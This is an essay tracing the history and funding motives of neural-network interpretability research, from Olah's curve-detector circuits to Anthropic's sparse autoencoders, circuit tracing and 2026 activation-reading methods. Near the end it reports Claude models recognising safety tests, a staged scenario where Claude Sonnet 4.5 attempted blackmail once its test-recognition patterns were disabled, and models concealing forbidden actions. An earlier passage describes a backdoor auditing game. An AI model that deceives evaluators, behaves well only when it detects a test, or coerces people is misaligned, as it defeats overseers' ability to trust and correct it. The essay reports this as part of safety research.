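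*Zoom In*, which opened the Circuits thread in March 2020, turned this way of working into a programme with three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, which the group called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested versions of their own first and third claims.

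Universality matters because if each network had its own internal structure, researchers would have to start again with every new model. The evidence for it in 2020 was thin. The group had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other well-known image networks, and it called this evidence anecdotal.

Some of the other findings were harder to dismiss as researchers seeing what they expected. Nobody on the team had predicted, for example, that InceptionV1 would contain neurons that respond when one side of a patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth, which often happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the thread, points out that these neurons aren't simply edge detectors, because they also fire where the detail changes without any object boundary.

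The network also handles dogs' heads in a more orderly way than it needs to, since it could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Over several layers, it processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to either.

After InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector from wheels and windows, it spreads the car signal in the next layer across neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The group called this superposition. It makes the network's weights harder to interpret, because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight may stand for 25 different relationships. The group insisted that the cat-and-car neuron does not respond to a feature that cats and cars share.

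### Testing the curve detectors

Many researchers doubted in 2020 that neurons beyond the first layers had clear meanings. Some believed image networks detected little more than texture. The group chose curves as a test case because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that everyone accepted, and because a computer can draw curves in any size and orientation. Ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different angle.

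*Zoom In* gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. Images optimized to activate these neurons reliably show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial curves activate them at the expected angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. When a photograph is rotated, one neuron stops firing as the neuron for the next angle starts. The weights leading into the neurons implement a method of detecting curves, and later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals. A version of the circuit with handwritten weights also behaves much like the original. Visual neuroscientists had long used photographs, artificial stimuli and rotation to study biological neurons.

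*Curve Detectors* applied the tests in most detail to one neuron, number 379 in its layer. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so the team traced the activation back to the previous layer and confirmed that the clocks' curved rims caused it. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Almost all the strong activations came from curves.

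Most activations are weak, however, and many weak ones came from images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve, so the neuron looks unreliable if every activation counts equally. The team weighted each activation by its size, since a strong signal has more effect on later layers. If a neuron outputs 20 on 10% of patches, 600 on 0.5% and nothing on the rest, the strong activations are under 5% of the times it fires but contribute 3 of the 5 units of its average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

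The other 45% is a lot for a neuron whose meaning is supposed to be clear. The team attributed it to noise and labelling mistakes, and had some evidence of mistakes. Cammarata had stared at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and tracing the activations back revealed faint curves in pictures where he had missed them. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on trusting the team's method over its blind test.

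Artificial curves gave a cleaner result, with the best raising the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing colour or brightness made little difference. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also don't cover every angle evenly. Gorton (2024), working at a small San Francisco company, returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders and found more curve detectors in the gaps, spread across neurons that had looked uninterpretable. The original team had found real features but missed some because it looked mainly at one neuron at a time.

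### Writing the circuit by hand

The most demanding test was to build the detector from its description. The curve neurons take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Write *e*(p, θ) for the activation of an early detector with orientation θ at position p in a five-by-five grid, and *w*(p, θ) for the weight on it. Leaving out the smaller inputs, the neuron's output is

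activation = max(0, b + Σ w(p, θ) · e(p, θ)), summed over all positions and orientations

In the trained network, the neuron's large positive weights lie along the path of the curve it detects. At each point on the path, early detectors whose orientation matches the curve there get positive weights, while those with the opposite orientation get negative weights. Away from the path, the weights are small. Rotating the whole pattern gives the next neuron in the family.

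Olah used these rules to set the weights of a small network by hand, and Cammarata extended it for publication. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handmade neurons with the originals on artificial curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and angles. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a picture, because a copy that lacked a major part of the mechanism should have behaved differently. The comparison can't rule out a second, rarer function that only shows up in photographs.

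In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit the team had understood this carefully had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. The team had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and had devoted two long articles to a single family of curve detectors.

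It is hard to see who else would have paid for years of work on one network. Machine-learning conferences mostly rewarded researchers for beating a benchmark, which a network that only matches an existing one at detecting curves does not do. *Zoom In* acknowledged that some earlier interpretability research had studied networks for their own sake, as natural objects, but this style had become less common. Any laboratory with a copy of InceptionV1 could have used the techniques, but the decision to spend years on one network was unusual, so the reasons for it are important.

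### Olah's reasons, by date

Olah became interested in neural networks in 2012 or 2013, when he was about 19 and living in Toronto. He had left university and held a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for young people to pursue their own projects, and he was spending it on 3D printers. He attended a seminar where the physicist Michael Nielsen was trying out material for a textbook on neural networks, and became obsessed with the fact that networks could do things nobody knew how to program.

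Olah's ties to effective altruism are about as old. He was already friends with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student who gave much of his stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he met Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, through Amodei. Karnofsky told him the 3D printers were not a valuable project. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether Karnofsky had suggested machine learning instead, Olah said no, and that he was excited about it for separate reasons.

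The evidence of safety motivation from the following years is solid. Dylan Matthews met Olah at Effective Altruism Global in 2015, and in 2016, a year after DeepDream, Olah co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and others. That paper is better evidence of concern about AI than of a plan to use interpretability for safety. Its five problems include side effects and reward hacking, but it mentions understanding what networks do only in a list of related efforts.

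In 2018, the *Building Blocks* article linked interpretability to safety. It argued that people could use interpretability tools to give a model feedback on how it reaches its decisions, and so train it to be right for the right reasons. It also warned that the model might learn to fool the tools.

The fullest account of Olah's safety reasons for interpretability is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 after long exchanges with him. It gives four reasons, in Olah's order of importance. Interpretability could catch a dangerous flaw in a model before a company releases it. It could let engineers design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error. It could support feedback on a model's reasoning, as in the 2018 article. Finally, people could use a trained network as a "microscope", studying what it has learned about the world without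 letting it act.

The first of these shaped the OpenAI team's plans. The team practised an auditing game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Someone who only wanted to know how vision networks work would have had less reason to invent this game.

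Olah said that Hubinger had described his views fairly accurately, but objected to taking all the credit. He attributed much of what seemed new in them to a separate intellectual community loosely gathered around *Distill*, and he warned that its members would not all agree with him, especially about safety. Nielsen and Shan Carter, a designer who worked with Olah at Google and OpenAI, contributed a great deal to the microscope idea, and Cammarata coined the phrase "microscope AI".

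The *Distill* articles mostly give scientific reasons for their work. Google Research's blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* (2017) opened with the question of whether readers had ever wondered what goes on inside a neural network. *Zoom In* compares its methods to the early microscope and doesn't mention catastrophe. Yet Hubinger recommended it on an AI-safety forum soon after Olah and colleagues published it, calling it a big step towards machine learning that puts understanding first.

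In his 2021 interviews with 80,000 Hours, Olah said he cared about understanding networks "for safety reasons" and also because their abilities were such a strange fact about the world. In the interview about his technical work, he said biologists would fight one another to study an alien organism that could do what networks do. He also disliked the idea of a future in which people live safely among machines they don't understand. Two years later, in the talk that compared pictures to variable names, he set out the long-term safety goal of showing that a model contains no features that would lead it to deliberately do some harmful thing. But he said he was moved most by a belief that networks are full of beautiful structure.

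### How much the testimony can settle

Recollections like these are unreliable on details, and remembered motives are harder to check than dates. In the introduction, the interviewer dates *Distill* to 2018, although the journal published an article in 2016, and says Olah spent four years at Google Brain, while Olah himself guessed five or six.

Olah gave the interviews, though, just after joining a company founded on safety concerns, to an organisation whose audience shared those concerns. He had good reason to stress safety, so his insistence on curiosity is more believable there than it would be in a scientific article. The omission of safety from *Zoom In* means little, because he was trying to persuade machine-learning researchers, many of whom would have found talk of catastrophe off-putting.

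Olah made a remark that bears directly on the counterfactual when he compared research to a market in which a scientist can do well by working on what others undervalue. They might do this by caring about something others neglect, such as safety, or by having an insight others lack. He put himself in the second group. He was betting that anyone willing to put in enough effort could really understand a network, and he thought most other people weren't making that bet.

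If he was right about himself, he would probably have gone on studying networks without any fear of AI. That implies a high value of *q* in the formula for delay, where *q* is the share of the work that would go ahead for other reasons. But his testimony, even if sincere, can't show that curiosity alone would have sustained thousands of hours on one network, because he had both motives before his first job in the field and never had to work with only one.

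### Colleagues and backers

There is much less evidence about the motives of most of the others. There is no sign that Mordvintsev, who started this line of work, was thinking about AI risk. He later published work on simulated cells that grow into patterns, also in *Distill*. Nielsen was interested in explaining ideas and in tools that help people think, which he and Carter wrote about for the journal. Arvind Satyanarayan, who worked on *Building Blocks* while visiting Google, came from research on data visualization.

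Cammarata, who did much of the detailed work on curves, brought in ideas from systems biology, the study of how the parts of living cells interact. In *Curve Detectors*, he justified the work by pointing to a scientific dispute over whether neurons have meanings. He and most of his co-authors worked for OpenAI, whose stated mission was to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, but that is poor evidence of what they themselves cared about.

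The project also attracted people whom OpenAI didn't pay. Its public chat channel had over 300 members by mid-2020, though only about 20 were active, and more than 600 by January 2021. Neuroscientists gave advice, and Brian Wandell of Stanford persuaded the team in 2019 to study families of neurons together. Curiosity was enough to bring in volunteers and critics, but they joined a programme that Olah's team had already defined, so their involvement doesn't show that anyone would have started it independently.

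Google paid for the work from DeepDream to *Building Blocks*. Jeff Dean, a leader of Google Brain, had hired Olah as an intern after hearing him give a talk, and the internship lasted two years. Olah could instead have studied in Montreal under Bengio, a co-author of the 2009 paper on activation maximization, who had accepted him as a doctoral student. Neither offer depended on an interest in AI safety.

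An organisation with a safety mission made the clearest difference when Olah moved to OpenAI. He wanted to build a team around his own approach and publish its results as it went. By his account, Dean and his manager at Google were very supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. Google hadn't refused to fund interpretability, and it might have let him continue alone or with a few collaborators. But to build a team without OpenAI, he would have needed another employer willing to pay several people to trace the weights of an old image classifier.

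Olah told 80,000 Hours that he wanted *Distill* to help researchers get academic credit for clear explanations and interactive diagrams, which universities tended to ignore. According to Hubinger, the journal was also meant to help move machine learning away from chasing benchmarks and towards understanding. These aims are compatible, but only the second has much to do with safety.

The journal's backers were equally mixed. It announced a prize for clear writing about machine learning, with a $125,000 endowment from Olah, Dean, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the AI company DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker where Matthews now works. Only Open Philanthropy was a charity with reducing AI risk among its declared priorities, and the prize covered explanations of any subject in machine learning.

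Running *Distill* proved harder than Olah had hoped. He concluded that the main obstacle was the effort good explanations take, rather than career incentives, and that people write them only if they badly want to. The community was also so small that the editors often published in their own journal, which some outsiders called corrupt. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had to step in to handle the review of "Feature Visualization". The editors suspended publication in July 2021. Olah had left OpenAI the previous December, and he took the circuits programme to Anthropic.

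## Anthropic's interpretability team, 2021–2026

Anthropic made interpretability a priority from its founding in 2021, although it sold no product until 2023, and moved the research from image classifiers to language models. Some of the later results needed only small networks and an unusual question, but others needed a company's own language model and many engineers. Few organisations had these resources, and fewer would have used them for interpretability.

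### Why a start-up paid for it

Amodei gives safety as the main reason for interpretability research. He worries that training could produce a model that deceives people, and says that trying to detect this by talking to the model is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A researcher who could read the model's internal computations wouldn't have to rely on its answers. The same ability might also show what a model knows about making weapons and help companies block prompts that get around its safeguards.

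He has commercial reasons too. Lenders are legally required to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. He wants Anthropic to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. Anthropic makes the same pitch to businesses in an information sheet, which describes a possible audit trail for each of a model's outputs.

The commercial reasons probably mattered little in 2021, when Anthropic had no customers. Even in 2025, Amodei described commercial use as something Anthropic would be trying to do. His account is a chief executive's recollection, and he admits that his own experience influences it, but it is supported by what Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022. They said that much of their interest in superposition was practical. They wanted to list every feature in a model because that might let them show that it would never deliberately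 deceive anyone. A good sample of features can satisfy a scientist who is curious about networks, but ruling out a hidden danger requires all of them.

The team moved to language models because of the same worry. Amodei and several other founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and they expected such models to become far more powerful. InceptionV1, an image classifier, had not raised that concern. But university researchers were already studying the insides of language models for their own reasons, so such research didn't depend on concern about safety. Anthropic's team was more unusual in keeping the *Distill* group's aim of explaining a whole network.

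### Attention heads, 2021–2022

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The neurons handle one token at a time. Separate components called attention heads carry information between tokens. InceptionV1 had nothing like attention heads, so the team needed new methods.

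In December 2021 it published a mathematical framework for taking attention heads apart. Let xᵢ be the vector at token i. Leaving out a scaling constant, a head first decides how much attention aᵢⱼ token i pays to each earlier token j, then adds up what it has collected:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ)

amount added at token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The matrix W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. Programmers usually store each of these as two smaller matrices, neither of which means much alone. Researchers can multiply the two together, and then by the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, to get a grid of numbers they can read. One entry might show how much attending to the token "Paris" raises the probability that the next token is "France".

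The team began with attention-only transformers of at most two layers. In those with two layers, it found pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a novel contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, a page later, "Mrs" again. A first-layer head records in the vector for "Dalloway" that the previous token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head uses that information to attend to "Dalloway" and raises its probability as the next token. The team called this second head an induction head. It needs at least two layers because it uses the output of an earlier head.

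Induction heads may account for much of in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tested this on 34 transformers during training. The team switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times to see what each contributed. Most of the models' in-context learning ability appeared in a short period early in training, just as the induction heads formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the ability's appearance shifted to match. The evidence is weaker for large models, which may use other mechanisms as well.

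A university group could have produced the 2021 framework, since the mathematics is linear algebra and anyone could train the small models on modest equipment. But few people had a reason to spend months on transformers too simple to be useful in the hope of later understanding useful ones. The study of induction heads was harder to do elsewhere because it required a range of models, some of them large, saved at many points during training. Google and OpenAI had such models, but most universities did not. This became less of an obstacle in 2023, when EleutherAI, a non-profit group, released the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were each saved at 154 points during training.

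The team could also ignore conference deadlines. After *Distill* stopped publishing, the team put its papers on its own website as long interactive articles and invited outside researchers to comment on some of them. It also posted short notes on unfinished work, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A senior researcher at a company can work this way more easily than a doctoral student who needs conference papers to get a job. The early *Distill* articles had come out of Google, so this freedom depended more on a tolerant employer than on a safety mission. Self-publishing also meant that the work often appeared without the anonymous review a conference would have required.

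### A toy model of superposition, 2022

The team got stuck when it turned from attention heads to neurons. A few neurons in its language models responded to a recognisable word or concept, but most responded to a mix of unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation for why neurons were harder to interpret in language models than in vision models. Olah pointed out in 2023 that a single photograph contains many vertical edges, while his own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens. Features that rare almost never occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference.

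Nobody could test this directly on a language model, since nobody had a list of its true features to compare with its neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented the features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network has to squeeze n features into a smaller number m of hidden values, h, and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

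Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize the error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden value. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store both by giving them opposite signs, W = [1, −1]. If it stores both, with b at zero, and only the first feature is present, at 0.6, then h is 0.6. The first output is 0.6 and the second is max(0, −0.6) = 0, so both are correct. If both features are present at 0.6, they cancel and the network can't recover either one.

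Whether sharing pays depends on how often this happens. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and suppose that both features matter equally. A network that keeps only the first feature does best by always guessing the average for the second. The expected errors are then:

keep one feature: p/3 − p²/4

store both: p²/3

If both features are always present (p = 1), keeping one gives an error of 0.08 and storing both gives 0.33. If each is present a tenth of the time (p = 0.1), keeping one gives 0.031 and storing both gives 0.003. Storing both is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The max function removes the negative value that one feature wrongly produces in the other's output. Without it, storing more features than there are hidden values is never worthwhile.

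Larger versions behaved similarly. With five features and two hidden values, the network stored only the two most important features when all of them were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. The changes between arrangements were abrupt. Another version learned to calculate the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons, which showed that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

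The experiment proved that superposition can happen, but it couldn't show how much of it happens in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be peculiar to their toy model. In October 2026, Cammarata's challenge reopened the question of how much superposition real models contain. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) had one main function. thezvi considers the work important but warns against comparing this figure directly with the 1.7% from 2023. If Cammarata is right, Anthropic spent years on a problem that was less severe than it looked. Without Anthropic, a field that kept studying neurons might then have lost less than the number of papers on superposition suggests.

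This result needed the least money. Olah told his 2023 audience that superposition was well suited to researchers without much computing power. Tom McGrath at DeepMind and Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, had reproduced the basic experiments by the time Anthropic's paper came out. Redwood followed a month later with *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which used a different toy network. That network adds up its neurons' outputs before the error is measured, so it doesn't have to recover each feature separately, and it showed superposition under a narrower range of conditions than Anthropic's did.

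Anthropic's and Redwood's results came close together, but Sachan said that Anthropic's work had inspired Redwood's, and Redwood is itself a safety organisation. The episode shows that a second group could do the research once someone had posed the problem. It's poor evidence that people outside the safety community would have posed it in 2022. However, mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, had long had most of the relevant theory.

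### Sparse autoencoders, 2023–2024

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers next need to find those directions. Elhage and colleagues recognised this as a fairly standard sparse coding problem but warned that solving it for a large language model would be a major engineering challenge. Researchers had already tried a related method on transformers in 2021. In October 2023, according to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. The team extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including features for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

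The autoencoder turns a language model's activations x at one token into feature activations fᵢ, then rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the pattern that switches feature i on, dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and cᵢ and b are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to represent each token with as few features as it can. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

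The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 10, its direction has length 1, and λ is 5. The autoencoder chooses f to minimize (10 − f)² + 5f, which gives 7.5, a quarter below the true strength. With the same λ, it sets a feature with a true strength below 2.5 to zero. This removes some noise, but it can also remove faint signals that matter.

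Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features, and trained autoencoders of three sizes. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features never switched on in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team called these dead:

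| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Features that switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features found in this model therefore consists mostly of features that the team never saw activate, although a few of those may just activate very rarely.

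The live features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. To test whether features affect behaviour, the researchers held them at artificial values. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

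Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that a complete search with existing methods would take far more computing power than training Claude had. They had no independent measure of success, since a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything to a person. They also noted that a model may spread one feature across several layers, where an autoencoder trained on a single layer won't find it properly. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Missing features matter more for safety than for science, because the original reason for attacking superposition was to get a complete list.

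*EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, a post on an AI-safety forum, argued that the team had shown attractive examples without showing that its method beat alternatives at finding and fixing faults in models. It also accused Anthropic of overselling the work as safety research. The complaint about missing comparisons is largely fair. Templeton and colleagues compared some features with directions found by simple probes, and the features usually steered Claude better. However, they gave the probes only a few examples and described the comparison as limited. As for overselling, they had repeatedly warned readers not to infer too much about safety.

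The Sonnet experiment needed model access, engineering work and computing power, all of which were scarce in universities. Claude's weights were private, and Anthropic did not disclose even the model's size. The paper's list of contributions credits at length the people who spread the training over many chips, shuffled enormous files of activations and built tools for browsing millions of features. Other teams at Anthropic had trained Claude and ran the computers.

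In 2024, only a leading AI company could have done this to a leading model. OpenAI did so a few weeks after Anthropic, publishing a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Several of the researchers had belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. People worried about dangerous AI therefore took part in the work at both companies, which suggests that money and access weren't enough by themselves, though two companies are a small sample.

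The one-layer experiment is easier to imagine without Anthropic, because Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working separately, published similar results on small language models at about the same time. By the following May, Cunningham was a co-author of the Sonnet paper and had done much of its analysis of how completely the features covered particular subjects. As Anthropic grew, it drew in some outside researchers who might have continued this work without it, so the outside field looks weaker than it would have been otherwise.

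### Circuit tracing, 2025

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 the team published a method for tracing the steps, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The method replaces the model's neurons with a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder instead predicts what the neurons will output, so its features stand in for the computation itself. In the cross-layer version, features in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer:

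ŷₗ = Σ D(k→l) fₖ, summed over layers k up to l

Here fₖ is the list of active features in layer k, the matrix D(k→l) gives their effect on layer l, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of that layer's neurons. This partly deals with the problem of features spread over several layers. For a given prompt, the researchers also freeze each head's attention pattern. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, so they can graph which features affected which.

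When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found that when the model wrote rhyming poems, features for the rhyme word were active before it began the line ending in that word. Amodei cites both cases as evidence that researchers can now follow a model's reasoning.

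The team reported that its graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, so the successes are a selected group. It also reported that even the successful graphs captured only part of what the model did. Reading a graph took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, which is sometimes the most important step. Each graph also contains unexplained remainders wherever the transcoder fails to match the neurons. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, too many for people to examine at this rate.

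Circuit tracing is the strongest evidence for the view that the programme depended on its sponsor. The researchers needed a capable model, a lot of computing power, engineers to make graphs with thousands of connections usable, and results from the previous four years. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) explained how to treat attention heads, "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) gave a reason to look for overlapping directions, and the work on autoencoders provided a method for finding them. A rich laboratory that took up the subject in 2024 could have read all this on Anthropic's website, but someone had to fund the research when it produced nothing to sell.

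Even so, not all of this work was Anthropic's. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had described transcoders for single layers in 2024. Any company with enough money could plausibly have assembled the pieces, but it is harder to name one without a safety mission that would have started in 2021 and kept going while researchers could not interpret most neurons.

### Who was on the team

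Author lists are a poor guide to the size of the interpretability team, since they include colleagues from elsewhere in the company and leave out members who were busy with other work. The 2022 toy-model paper has 16 authors but marks only about six as core contributors, and one of those six, Martin Wattenberg, was at Harvard. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues put the team at 18 people and "growing fast", while their paper had 26 authors. A 2026 paper on readable activations has 20 authors.

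Although small for a company, a team of eighteen is large for a university group, particularly with several experienced software engineers on it. It is also larger than the handful of people who worked on circuits at OpenAI. Anthropic's main staffing contribution may have been hiring engineers for a subject in which academic groups mostly relied on students.

Several team members came from other sciences, though there seems to be no published count. Joshua Batson, who helped lead the circuit-tracing work, trained as a mathematician. Tom Henighan, who led the project on Claude 3 Sonnet, has a doctorate in physics, and Adam Jermyn was an astrophysicist. Jack Lindsey came from theoretical neuroscience. Shan Carter, who managed the team in 2024, came from the *Distill* group.

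Some of them might well have studied networks without any worry about AI. In his 2023 talk, Olah listed advantages that would appeal to any neuroscientist: a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network without damaging it, see every connection and its strength, and give a colleague an exact copy to experiment on. Lindsey's earlier field already used artificial networks as models of the brain, so studying them directly was a small step. It is less clear what a physicist would have done without that worry. Jared Kaplan, another physicist at Anthropic, became known for work on how models improve as they grow, and someone with the same training could easily have spent these years making models bigger.

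A scientific background also doesn't rule out concern about AI. Cunningham and others had worked on interpretability within the safety community before joining, and Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 account of Olah's views, is an author of the 2026 paper on readable activations. The team's careers show at most that curiosity about networks was common enough to staff such a group. Those people still needed an employer, and Anthropic offered jobs because it considered the work necessary for safety. Anthropic still describes the team's subject as "a foundation for AI safety" on its *Research* page.

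### Readable activations and a change of plan, 2026

The team's most important work of 2026 puts less effort into dividing a model into parts and more into finding out what it is representing at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training aims to minimize

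‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The bottleneck here is a passage of text, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it is a short list of active features that someone then has to interpret. Words are discrete, so training can't adjust them slightly, as it does weights. Instead, the system generates different descriptions and becomes more likely to produce those from which R recovers the activation well.

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. In practice, the descriptions read as plausible English and became more informative during training on three Claude models, and the team used other methods to check the examples it relied on. The team applied the technique to Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The Decoder reports that in 10 of 16 safety evaluations, the descriptions indicated in more than 5% of cases that the model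 recognised it was being tested. In most of the 16, the model almost never stated this in its output.

In July the team introduced the Jacobian lens, a way of reading which words a model is disposed to use even when it doesn't write them. The team used it to identify a small set of internal patterns that seem to act as a working memory. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes several tests. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six. Suppressing the whole set left the model fluent but unable to reason in several steps. In a staged blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" appeared among the patterns before Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything. When researchers disabled those patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising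 the test.

Both methods require access to a model's activations, and the first also requires enough computing power to train two copies of the model. But Anthropic released code and trained examples for popular open models, so outside groups can now repeat much of the work. A company without a safety mission would have uses for a tool that explains its product's mistakes, but it would have less reason to look for signs that the product behaved well only because it had detected a test.

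On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) confirmed that the team's goals had changed. The team had historically concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude and other systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

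In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. Like Anthropic's team, it justified the change by the need to make AI safe. People who feared dangerous AI had funded several years of work on complete explanations when few others would. As models grew more capable, the same fear gave both teams a reason to settle for partial explanations.

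## Reverse-engineering of networks in neuroscience and early connectionism

Researchers were explaining how trained networks work internally decades before anyone funded them to do so out of concern about AI safety. In the 1980s connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, wanted to see what those units had learned. Neuroscientists hoped that trained networks would help them understand brain cells. By 2013 two neuroscientists had worked out how a network of 1,000 units performed a memory task.

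### What hidden units learned, 1986–1991

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and identical structures. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output all the relatives who fitted. For Colin and "aunt", for instance, it had to output both of his aunts. The trees yielded 104 such questions, and Hinton used 100 of them for training.

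Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show that any two people were alike. But the network had to represent all 24 people with six hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Hinton drew the weights leading into these six and could see directly from them what several of the units represented. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of the six tracked sex, which was surprising at first. Hinton explained that a word like "aunt" already fixes the sex of the answer, and he found that one of the relationship units did nothing but predict it. Of the four questions held back from training, the network got all four right in one run and three in another.

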